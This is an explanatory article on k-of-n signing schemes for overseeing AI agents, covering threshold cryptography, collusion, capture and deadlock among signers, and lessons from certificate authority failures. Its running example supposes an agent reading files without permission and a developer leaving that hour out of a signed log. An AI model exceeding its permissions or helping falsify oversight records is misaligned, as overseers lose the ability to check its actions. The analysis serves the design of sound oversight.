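# AI oversight by a small group of signers: collusion, capture and deadlock

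## What it means for a few parties to sign off on AI

Some plans for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) name a handful of organisations, several of which must each digitally sign a record of what an AI system did before anyone relies on it, or a risky step before the system takes it. Many of these plans concern AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the principle that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. This requires records that the company running the agent cannot secretly alter, and someone outside the company to vouch for them.

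A signer is any party whose digital signature the arrangement requires, alone or with others, before a record, action or rule counts as accepted.

### Signatures, hashes and chains

A digital signature is a string of numbers that a signer computes from a document and a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the string, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the check gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show a signed statement to a third party as evidence. This matters a good deal for oversight, because the signer cannot easily disown the statement later.

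A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed from its contents with a public formula. If the file changes by one character, the hash changes too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose mail gateway hashes every attachment an AI agent sends. An auditor can compare that hash with the one a person approved beforehand to check whether the agent sent the same file. Signers generally sign a document's hash, which lets them commit to a very long record by signing a few dozen characters.

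In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, uses such a chain, and the organisation signs every entry. If someone later alters entry 10, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 11, so the forger has to rewrite entry 11 and every entry after it. The latest hash therefore depends on the whole history. This gives little protection against the organisation itself, which holds the signing key and could rebuild and re-sign the chain from any point. *ATI* therefore requires the auditor to test the chain against a checkpoint, an earlier state of the log that another party has kept.

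An attestation is a signed statement that the signer saw, checked or approved something. It shows who made the statement, but not whether the statement is true. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that when an organisation signs the records of its own agents, the signature commits the organisation to the records' accuracy but does not prove that the recorded actions happened. Much of what goes wrong in these arrangements happens because a signed statement can be false.

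Requiring only one signature also means relying entirely on one signer. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, give the example of a bank employee who signs off on high-value transactions and turns dishonest. The usual answer is a k-of-n rule, under which people accept a statement once at least k of n named signers have signed it, where k is the threshold. The signers can each sign separately, or they can hold shares of a single key and produce one joint signature, called a threshold signature, when at least k of them take part.

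### What the signers sign

In AI oversight a small group may have to sign four rather different things.

The most familiar thing to sign is a log of what a system did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every outside service an agent calls should sign a receipt of what it observed and publish it, encrypted, to a public log. The agent's owner would then not have to rely on what the agent, or the company running it, reports.

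Signing off on an action means approving it before it happens. In a small example from *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for managing the financial risk of AI agents, payment for a job ordered by an AI assistant is released only with two of three signatures, the assistant's own and that of either the human customer or an underwriter. In the design in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), no signer can substitute for another. Before an agent can put new software into service, it must collect attestations from the system that tested the code, the system that recorded its review and the system that scanned it for security flaws. If any of them is missing, the request is refused.

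Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips, each sealed together with a second processor that enforces rules on how the chip may run. In their basic version, new rules bind everyone, and they take effect only when every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has signed them. The wider proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), allows the signers to be anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

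An audit finding is a judgement, which makes it the hardest of the four to check from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts should use confidential information to verify the leading AI companies' safety and security claims, and should publish conclusions that users, investors and insurers can rely on.

### A log that needs three of five

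In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) runs many AI agents for its customers and keeps a hash-chained log of what they do. Each evening it sends the latest hash to five outside bodies and lets them inspect the entries it covers. The five are a state agency, two firms that evaluate AI models, a university and a cloud company. Each is supposed to check that the new log extends the previous day's without altering it, and that a sample of entries agrees with records kept elsewhere. The developer's customers and its insurer accept the day's log once any three of the five have signed.

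The arrangement can fail through a false approval, in which enough signers approve something they should not have. For example, an agent spends an hour reading files it had no permission to open, the developer leaves that hour out of the log, and three bodies sign anyway. The arrangement can also fail when the log is accurate but too few signers approve it.

Collusion is a secret agreement among signers to sign, or to withhold signatures, against the purpose of the arrangement. In the example, the two evaluators and the cloud company could agree to pass the shortened log without any flaw in the cryptography. Deployed systems already rely on this not happening. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, offers AI summaries of private messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the user's device checks the code on the AI server against a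 ledger kept by a third party before it sends anything. NCC Group, a security firm that Meta hired to assess the service, identifies the third party in its *Public Report* (2025) as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. NCC Group's full assessment (2025) found targeted attacks on individual users infeasible, assuming Meta does not collude with an outside company such as Cloudflare.

Capture is slower than collusion and needs no conspiracy. A signer or auditor comes to serve the party it is meant to check, through money, ties, access or dependence. The cloud company in the example may rent the developer its computers. The evaluators may earn most of their income from the developer, or need its goodwill to see the next model early. They can all serve the developer without promising anything, simply by giving it the benefit of the doubt when it matters. Financial dependence of this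 kind is common. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that in most third-party audits of algorithms today, the auditor is a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Capture is also harder to prove than collusion, since there may be no agreement for an investigator to find.

Liveness means that signers sign legitimate requests in time, and losing it results in deadlock. For example, the university might lose its key, the state agency might shut down for lack of a budget, and one evaluator might be in a contract dispute with the developer. The two remaining signers would be one short of the three required, so an accurate log would not be accepted. Signers can also cause deadlock deliberately, either because they have colluded to withhold their signatures or because each wants a concession before signing.

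Honest signers can also give a false approval if the same fault misleads several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both evaluators might sample the log with the same AI model and miss the same gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the number of checks gives little assurance when the checks share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. Signatures from three organizations may therefore provide little more assurance than one. Handing the signers' work to software makes the problem worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that giving an action and its review to separate AI agents offers weaker security than giving them to separate people.

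### Why the remedies conflict

Requiring more signatures makes false approval harder but deadlock easier. If the five-body log needed four signatures instead of three, a dishonest developer would have to win over or deceive one more body. But it would take only two silent bodies to block the log, not three. If the log needed all five signatures, one body could block it by losing its key or holding a grudge.

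The number of signatures required affects what a developer gains by capturing signers. Suppose the developer controls two of the five, say the cloud company and one evaluator. Under the three-of-five rule, those two can't pass a false log by themselves or block a true one. Under the four-of-five rule, they still can't pass a false log by themselves, but they can block a true one that would embarrass the developer. The stricter rule therefore protects better against false logs but makes true ones easier to block. Which abuse matters more depends on what happens when a log isn't accepted. If the agents must halt until the signatures arrive, the developer has a strong reason to get them, but if the agents can keep running, deadlock is convenient for the developer.

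Cryptographers ran into the same trade-off long before AI agents. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) describes three parties who each hold a share of one signing key and must all take part in every signature. A thief who steals two of the shares still cannot work out the key, but any one party can stop all signing by not answering. The paper's examples are meant partly to correct the belief that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

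Another approach is to keep the same threshold and appoint more signers. With nine bodies and a threshold of three, deadlock is unlikely because seven of them would have to fail to sign. But a dishonest developer can then look for three compliant signers among nine bodies instead of five, and the last four appointed may well have less skill and fewer scruples than the first five.

The chip proposal shows how solving one problem can create another. Aarne and Petrie require every approver to sign a rule change, which protects each state from rules the others might write against it. They also want each set of rules to expire after some months, so that nobody keeps running on old ones. With both provisions in place, a dispute among the approvers could end with every chip locking down. Aarne and Petrie therefore allow a smaller number of approvers to extend the current rules. But if one signature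 is enough, a state could agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old rule for its own data centres. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but any two of three approvers could then hold the system hostage by refusing to extend the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies for parts of this and leave some of the details to further research.

How much delay is tolerable depends on what is being signed. A two-day delay in getting the third signature on a day's log probably does no harm, but an urgent security fix to the rules on a chip may not be able to wait. For permissions, Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations takes time and engineering effort, and would reserve the method for high-stakes actions.

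### Why the groups are small, and who watches them

Fifty signers would seem harder to corrupt or stall than five, at least if the threshold rose in proportion, but it would be hard to find that many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who know AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, who are free of commercial and political influence, and who can see confidential material such as a model's internals and training records. One condition for their plan to work is rapid growth in the number of capable auditors, which implies that there are too few now.

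The need for access further limits who can be a useful signer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically show outsiders confidential material under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Developers also have good reasons to limit how many people handle their secrets. Without such a contract, even a university department with excellent researchers can sign a log but check very little of what is in it. The bodies best placed to check are those the developer has already chosen to let in, which is one reason small groups and capture tend to go together.

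Few parties have the standing to approve rule changes. A party's signature on rules for the world's AI chips matters only if others will obey that party or at least bargain with it, so Aarne and Petrie assume that the signers will be a small set of powerful states and blocs. They concede that a larger and more diverse set would guard better against abuse. But it would also take longer to agree, and since every approver holds a veto, the one least concerned about risk would in effect decide how strict the rules can be.

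A small group of signers could have its own overseer, and Brundage and colleagues call for credible oversight of auditors. In the running example, this might be a sixth body that reviews how the other five reach their decisions. To do that well, it would need much the same skill and access as they have, and somebody would have to pay it. People would then have to decide whether to trust the sixth body, just as they did with the five. Published designs tend to assume that at least some parties can be trusted. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who propose a scale for grading an auditor's independence, assume that the outside witness to the evidence is uncompromised and that the parties do not collude through channels the scale leaves out. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services signing receipts is honest, and states that if they all collude with the company running the agent, the system cannot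 detect what they fabricate together.

Appointing someone to watch the signers moves the question of trust to the watcher, but it can still be worthwhile when the watcher's task is much simpler than the signers'. The signers need expertise and confidential access to judge whether an agent's actions were acceptable. A watcher who confirms that today's log contains yesterday's log unaltered needs only a computer and a copy of yesterday's hash, so a great many organisations could do it.

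## How signing by several parties works, and what each threshold costs

The five bodies in the running example can apply their three-of-five rule with separate signatures or with one threshold signature. Separate signatures need no new mathematics. The developer's customers check a threshold signature as though a single signer had made it. It relies on a way of splitting a secret that Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

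### Splitting a secret

Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up some documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number instead.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a randomly chosen slope, say 3, so its height at position x is 7 + 3x. The three people receive the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out where it crosses the axis. For example, the holders of the first and third shares see that the line rises by 6 over two positions, so its slope is 3, and they subtract 3 from 10 to get 7.

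One share alone should reveal nothing about the secret, but with ordinary arithmetic it can. If the second holder knows that the slope is a whole number, the secret must be 13 minus an even number, so it must be odd. Shamir avoids such leaks by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares. With the prime 17, the shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but the second holder can no longer rule out any secret from 0 to 16. A secret of 8 fits a slope of 11, because 8 + 22 = 30, which leaves 13 after division by 17. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all are equally likely, so a thief with one share couldn't work out the secret even with unlimited computing power.

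Higher thresholds need curves instead of lines. For a k-of-n rule, Shamir takes a polynomial

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

in which a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random, and hands out its values at x = 1, 2, …, n. Any k of these values determine the polynomial, while k − 1 of them leave the secret completely open. For three of five, the curve is a parabola and each body holds one point on it. Shamir points out that n = 2k − 1 makes for a robust arrangement. With five shares and a threshold of three, a fire can destroy two shares and a thief can copy two of the remaining three, yet the owners can still recover the key and the thief can't.

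Some holders can have more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company with a threshold of three, the president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can then act alone, and a vice-president needs only one colleague.

### Signing without assembling the key

The company in Shamir's paper uses the scheme to sign cheques. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine holds no secrets between cheques. But while it is signing, the whole key is in one place, so anyone who has tampered with the machine could copy the key and sign alone from then on. Five oversight bodies that distrust one another would have trouble agreeing on whose machine to use.

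Threshold signatures let the holders of key shares sign together without handing their shares over to a single machine. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme, FROST.

This is possible because recovering a shared secret only takes a weighted sum. In the example with the line, the secret equals 1.5 times the first share minus half the third: 15 − 8 = 7. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can work them out. A Schnorr signature, the type that FROST produces, has a similarly simple form. Its main component is

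z = r + c × s

where s is the secret key, r is a random number that the signer uses only once, and c is a number that anyone can compute by hashing the message together with some public values.

Since z is a sum, each holder can calculate part of it. Suppose c is 2, the first holder picks the random number 5, and the third picks 4. The first holder sends 5 + 2 × 15 = 35, and the third sends 4 + 2 × (−8) = −12. The parts add up to 23, the same result a single signer with the key 7 and the random number 9 would get from 9 + 2 × 7. Nobody has had to reassemble the key, and the random numbers prevent anyone from working out the shares from the parts.

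FROST produces a signature in two rounds. A coordinator, who may be one of the signers or an outsider, picks at least k participants. In round one, each participant generates two fresh random numbers and sends the coordinator a commitment to them, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. In round two, the coordinator sends the participants the message and the full list of commitments. Each participant combines its two numbers in a way that depends on the message and everyone's commitments, then returns its part of the signature, and the coordinator adds up the parts. Combining the numbers this way ties each part to one message and one set of signers, which protects against forgeries that were possible in earlier schemes.

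An attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 signers can't forge a signature but can easily block one, because a run fails unless every participant completes it honestly. If two of the five bodies sabotage the signing, only one of the ten possible trios consists of honest signers, so a coordinator that picked trios at random would fail nine times out of ten. The coordinator can identify a signer that sends a faulty part, but Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to notice a signer that doesn't answer, and to decide how to handle both faulty and unresponsive signers. In an abstract in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the programme of a July workshop on threshold schemes, the developers of a FROST variant warn that one misbehaving signer can stall signing indefinitely if the others cannot identify it.

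FROST also doesn't ensure that signers read what they sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications have each signer check the message, since otherwise a signer may sign whatever arrives. In the running example, the five bodies therefore need the log entries as well as the hash. A valid joint signature proves that at least three shares were used, but three automated systems could produce one without anybody opening the log.

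### Creating, replacing and refreshing shares

A dealer who generates the key and hands out the shares knows the whole key and could keep a copy. The signers can avoid this through distributed key generation, in which each signer draws a random line and tells every other signer the line's height at the recipient's position.

Suppose three signers draw the lines 2 + x, 4 + 4x and 1 − 2x. The first signer collects the three heights at position 1, which are 3, 8 and −1, and adds them to get 10. The other two do the same at positions 2 and 3 and get 13 and 16. These are the shares of the line 7 + 3x from before. The secret, 7, is the sum of 2, 4 and 1, but each signer knows only its own contribution.

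In practice the signers must also prove to one another that the numbers they sent are consistent. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira) reviews how this works in electronic voting, where several trustees share the key that decrypts the ballots. The simplest method without a dealer requires all n trustees to take part in decryption. Each makes a key, anyone can combine the public halves, and the code is about a dozen lines long, so a knowledgeable trustee can read it during the ceremony. But a single lost key prevents the count, and one society of cryptographers has already had to repeat an election for this reason. A k-of-n method tolerates lost keys, but it requires several rounds of secret messages between trustees and far more code, which even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing on the spot.

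The extra complexity also causes mistakes. Benaloh and colleagues show that one published k-of-n protocol for elections is insecure when most of the trustees are dishonest, a case its security proof missed. The voting system Belenios cites that proof and avoids the problem only because its protocol is slightly different. Three trustees sitting around a table can use a much simpler method, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them hold all three keys. For somewhat larger groups, Shoup (2025) offers a scheme for generating and redistributing shares that is easy to implement and should perform acceptably with up to about 13 holders, which is enough for most of the groups proposed for AI oversight.

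Shares also need renewing, because a patient thief might steal one this year and another next year. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new line through the same secret. If the slope changes from 3 to 5, the secret is still 7, but the shares become 12, 17 and 22. A thief who combines the first old share, 10, with the second new one, 17, gets the wrong secret, 3. The signers can renew the shares without a dealer if each contributes a random line through zero, because adding these lines changes the shares but not the secret. The public key stays the same, so the people who check signatures don't have to do anything.

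The same step lets a group replace a signer. The remaining signers redistribute the secret among the new membership, and the departing signer's old share doesn't work with the new ones. However, any k old shares from the same generation can still reveal the secret, so the remaining signers must destroy theirs. Cryptography cannot confirm that they have. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask designers to consider an intruder who takes over signers one after another while the group is recovering earlier victims. Submissions must discuss how a group would recover, but they don't have to include a mechanism for it.

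### NIST's work on a standard

NIST had no standard for threshold signatures as of November 2026. In January it published a call for teams of cryptographers to submit designs with open-source code and performance tests. The submissions will form public reference material that may inform later recommendations. The timetable set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions and planned a first report for about 2027.

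The timetable seems to have slipped. Teams must present a preview before they submit. NIST lists 60 previews in three rounds, including one for FROST, and the last talks took place only on 13 October. In late November, its page still said that NIST would confirm the deadlines after those talks. NIST's notes on threshold versions of Schnorr-type signatures have been a draft since 2022, according to its list of publications. The FROST specification comes from a research body, the Internet Research Task Force, and states that it is not a standard.

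FROST depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, and Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its own standardised signatures of this vulnerable kind by 2035. Threshold versions of the newer, quantum-resistant signatures are less mature. One of them, TALUS, had to be revised in 2026 after other researchers described an attack that could recover the key, as NIST records in the workshop programme. Oversight bodies that want quantum-resistant signatures now would find it easier to have each member sign separately, since NIST has already standardised several algorithms for individual signers.

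### One signature or a list of names

A joint signature is compact, but it may hide who signed. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) distinguishes private threshold signatures, which reveal nothing about the signers or the threshold, from accountable ones, which identify everyone who signed. FROST signatures are private. The simplest accountable scheme is a list of separate signatures, which Bitcoin users commonly use to protect shared funds.

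Privacy can be useful when a company splits its web server's key among several machines, since it may not want attackers to know how many machines they must break into or which ones are running. For approvals, accountability usually matters more. In Boneh and Komlo's example, three of a bank's five executives must authorise a transfer, and if the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three approved it.

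The main drawback of a list of separate signatures is that its size and the time it takes to check grow with the number of signers. A joint signature made with a common variant of FROST takes up 64 bytes, while three separate signatures of the same type take up 192. The difference could matter to a payment network that handles millions of transactions, but it hardly matters to five bodies that sign one log a day.

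A list of separate signatures also lets each customer apply its own rule. An insurer could insist that the university be among the three signers, or count the two evaluators as one if they had the same owner. With a joint signature, whoever set up the shares made that decision for everybody. A list also makes changes of membership visible, because verifiers must learn each new signer's public key. Under a joint key, the group could replace the university with a consultancy friendly to the developer, and the signatures would look the same.

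Some signers may have good reason to stay anonymous, such as fear of retaliation by the developer or a government. Boneh and Komlo designed TAPS (threshold, accountable and private signatures) for such cases. The signers first produce an accountable signature, which names them. A combiner then encrypts it and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the encrypted contents are a valid signature from enough signers without learning anything else. If something goes wrong, the holder of a secret tracing key can decrypt the signature and read the names. The scheme also prevents one set of signers from framing another.

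The holder of the tracing key, called the tracer, can make all the signatures accountable by publishing the key or permanently private by destroying it. If the tracer keeps the key secret, the public depends on the tracer to identify signers. A developer that held the key could identify the bodies that had signed an unwelcome finding, and a friendly tracer could decline to investigate a false one. The combiner also learns who signed.

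Later work tries to limit this dependence. Li, Zhang and colleagues object in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) that the scheme is centralised, and they spread combining and tracing over several parties. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds witnesses to the tracing, which the original design does not restrict. In other work, Boneh, Partap and Rotem combine accountability with the renewal of shares in *Accountable Threshold Signatures with Proactive Refresh* (2022). For the five-body log, a plain list still looks better unless some of the five have something to fear from being named.

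### Counting corrupt and absent signers

Whichever kind of signature a group uses, if k of its n signers must approve, then k corrupt signers are enough to approve something false, and n − k + 1 absent or unwilling signers are enough to block something true. Under a three-of-five threshold, both numbers are 3.

The number of signers needed to act, k, and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, so in a group of fixed size, raising one lowers the other. Only a larger group can raise both. Shamir describes this balance as giving a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block. Shamir's choice of n = 2k − 1 makes the two numbers equal.

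These counts cover only approval and blocking. A higher threshold is needed to stop a log operator from showing different versions to different readers, because one corrupt signer in five can sign two conflicting versions and help each reach three signatures. A cryptographer may also call a scheme secure without promising liveness. Brandão and Peralta require designers to state separate thresholds for separate properties, but they accept schemes in which a malicious participant can abort the signing, if the designers don't treat availability as critical.

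To see what the counts mean in practice, suppose that on a given evening each of the five bodies has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning that it will sign whatever the developer sends. Suppose also that each has a separate 5% chance of being absent, and that none of these events affects any other. If p is the chance that one signer is corrupt, the chance that at least k of n are corrupt is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

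where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers out of n. For three of five, there are ten ways to choose three corrupt signers, which gives 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.00113. Four or five corrupt signers add another 0.00003, so the total is about 0.00116, or 0.12%. The chance of blocking comes from the same formula, with absence in place of corruption and n − k + 1 in place of k.

| Rule | False approval | Blocking | False approval with a 1% shared fault |
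|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.00% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 1.00% |
| 3-of-9 | 0.84% | 0.000003% | 1.83% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1.00% |

Requiring all five signatures instead of three makes false approval about 3,700 times less likely, but true logs then go unapproved on more than one evening in five. Four-of-five is a compromise that some groups might accept. Adding four more bodies and leaving the threshold at three practically eliminates deadlock, but makes false approval seven times as likely. Five-of-nine makes both false approval and deadlock about 35 times less likely than three-of-five does, if the group can find nine bodies as reliable as the first five.

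These figures make the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because they assume that corrupt signers will sign true logs. If corrupt signers also refuse to sign logs that embarrass the developer, the chance that such a log fails rises from 0.12% to 0.8% under three-of-five, and from 22.6% to about 40% under five-of-five.

### A fault that all five share

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the signers fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that corrupts all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use, false approval under three-of-five rises from 0.12% to 1.11% (last column of the table). Raising the threshold to five lowers it only to 1.00%, because the shared fault would lead all five to sign. Deadlock would still block more than a fifth of the group's true logs.

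If the five bodies halved the probability of their shared fault, for example by using different software, false approval under three-of-five would fall to about 0.6%, well below the rate under five-of-five with the original fault. The rate of blocking would stay the same if the different software caused no extra absences.

A shared fault can raise the risk even if it affects only some of the signers. Suppose the two evaluators check the log with the same AI model, so that either both are corrupt or neither is, while the other three bodies remain independent. Each body still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but false approval under three-of-five rises from 0.12% to 0.73%, because a corrupt pair needs only one other corrupt body to reach the threshold.

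The 5% and 1% are illustrative, and real values would be hard to estimate. But 1% doesn't seem pessimistic for a shared fault, given how real key holders work. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically all run identical software, often on devices that the election's administrators supply, and press the buttons they are told to press. Whoever writes the software could therefore compromise all the trustees, even though they are nominally independent.

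Cryptography can enforce a threshold of three valid shares or signatures, but it cannot make the three holders independent. The formulas assume independence, which requires choosing signers with different owners, funders, software and sources of information.

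## What certificate authorities show about trusted signers

The web has relied on outside signers for about three decades, and many of their failures are on public record. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a public key and must determine whether the key belongs to the bank or to somebody intercepting the connection. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that browsers trust to sign certificates, each of which states that a particular key belongs to a particular site. Before signing, the CA is supposed to check that the applicant controls the site, for example by emailing a secret code to the site's official contact. The certificate doesn't certify anything else, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid one.

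Each browser or operating system comes with a list of the CAs it trusts, called a root store. A CA usually locks away its top-level key, the root, and uses it to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of ordinary websites. The browser follows these signatures upwards until it reaches a root on its list.

### One signature is enough

With few exceptions, any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any website, and the browser will accept it. This is in effect a 1-of-n rule. Ryan Hurst writes in *TOFU and the Web*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, that there are about 89 approved CAs and that the five largest issue 99% of the certificates in use.

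With n = 89 and k = 1, a legitimate site would go without a certificate only if all 89 CAs refused it, so deadlock is hardly a danger. But a single corrupt or careless CA is enough for a false approval. If each CA had a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁹, or about 59%. A bank can't protect itself by buying from the most secure CA, because a thief can still impersonate it with a certificate from a less secure one. Most of the 89 issue a very small share of certificates, but the risk each one adds depends on its security rather than its size.

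### DigiNotar and the public logs

In 2011 an attacker took full control of the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued certificates in the names of Google and many others. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* blames outdated software and poorly separated networks. Investigators found more than 500 fake certificates but never established the total. Someone used one to intercept many Iranians' connections to Google. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a hosting company's account, reports that roughly 300,000 Iranian internet addresses were involved and that DigiNotar knew of the fraud weeks before the public did.

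The interception came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to vouch for Google's sites, according to Dechonet's *What Happens When a Root CA Gets Compromised*. Few other site owners made a browser. All the major platforms soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, but its other victims had no comparable way to find out that somebody was impersonating them.

Certificate Transparency gives every site owner a way to find forged certificates for their site. A CA submits each new certificate to public logs run by different operators, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without these timestamps, as Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか*, a Japanese essay on a recent CA failure. If someone steals a CA's key and forges a certificate, these browsers will therefore reject it unless it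 is logged, and if it is logged, the site's owner can find it.

Log operators record certificates without judging whether they are genuine, so a site's owner has to search the logs for false ones or pay someone else to do so. The owner knows which certificates it ordered and can recognise a false one immediately. Requiring timestamps from more than one operator makes it harder for a single operator to help conceal a certificate. A dishonest operator could still show different readers different versions of a log, which is why logs supply proofs that no entries have been changed or removed, and why some designs add outside witnesses.

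### Symantec, WoSign and Entrust

The logs soon exposed violations by Symantec, a much larger CA than DigiNotar. In 2015 Google's monitoring software found that Symantec had issued a google.com certificate Google had not requested. SSLMate recounts that Symantec had created more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains over several years without the owners' permission. Google responded by making Symantec log every certificate it issued. In 2017 Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, used the company's log-searching service to find over 100 more certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks, and the investigation that followed uncovered further violations. Google announced that it would gradually withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates, a process that affected millions of websites and ran into 2018. The other major platforms also dropped Symantec.

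WoSign, a Chinese CA, had problems with competence and candour. In 2015 Stephen Schrauger, who administered only the medical section of a Florida university's website, accidentally received a WoSign certificate covering the university's main site. He then obtained two for the software host GitHub to demonstrate the fault. WoSign learned of the GitHub certificates but did not tell the browser makers, and the public heard about them only a year later. A 2016 investigation found that WoSign had secretly bought another CA, StartCom, and that both companies had backdated certificates to get round a deadline for retiring an obsolete hash function. All the major platforms eventually dropped both companies.

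Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* attributes Google's decision to a pattern of compliance failures and to promised improvements that Entrust did not deliver. *Entrust Considered Harmful Part 1* describes an earlier example, in which reviewers wanted Entrust to check certificates automatically before issuing them, not only afterwards. Entrust promised a release in April 2019, then moved the date to 1 May and then to 14 May. According to the essay, it took more than a year to add this basic step. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, planned to stop trusting two Entrust roots for websites in April 2026, according to its *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (2026). That document lists the roots under another CA, Sectigo.

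Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, after a year of what it called "patterns of concerning behavior". Entrust, Chunghwa and Netlock all lost Chrome's trust because they had repeatedly broken rules and promises, and nobody had to prove that a particular user had been harmed.

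Hurst estimates in *Exploring Browser Distrust* that browser makers withdraw trust from a CA about once every 15 months, though the 14 cases he lists between 2011 and 2024 suggest a rate closer to once a year. Smaller breaches are far more common. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 compliance incidents in the year to mid-2025. Many involve late disclosures or paperwork errors, so the count is a better measure of how closely people watch CAs than of how often users are in danger.

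The causes have also shifted from staff mistakes in manual procedures to faults in the design and configuration of automated systems, according to Wilson (2026) in *Mozilla News*, a March briefing for CAs and browser makers. CAs had often implemented the written rules incompletely in software. This warning is more relevant than the DigiNotar break-in to a group of AI overseers that automates its checks. Software that misapplies a rule can issue thousands of bad certificates before anyone checks, far more than a clerk would issue by making the same mistake.

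### What the audits missed

Browser makers require CAs to undergo regular audits, and the CA normally chooses and pays its own auditor. DigiNotar, WoSign, Symantec and Entrust all operated under this arrangement while their problems built up. WoSign is the clearest case of an audit failing. SSLMate notes that two faults were reported to the company in 2015 and neither appeared in its annual audit. This doesn't show that the fee influenced the auditor, because WoSign may not have told the auditor about the faults. Experiments on auditors' pay are a better test of how fees affect audits.

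Audit findings are the largest category in Wilson's table of 75 incidents, with 19. But an audit can miss a serious fault, as eMudhra, an Indian CA, discovered in October 2026. The company had created a set of intermediate keys at a ceremony in April 2025. Each private key should have been a random number more than a hundred digits long, but according to Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, one was the number 4 and others were 56 and 115. Anyone who noticed this could have signed certificates for any website.

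The fault went unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits, as Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. eMudhra traced it to a flaw in one step of the ceremony's procedure, which may explain why the audits missed it. An auditor who checks only that staff followed the procedure will not find an error in the procedure itself. Catching the fault would have required testing the resulting keys directly, which would have taken very little time.

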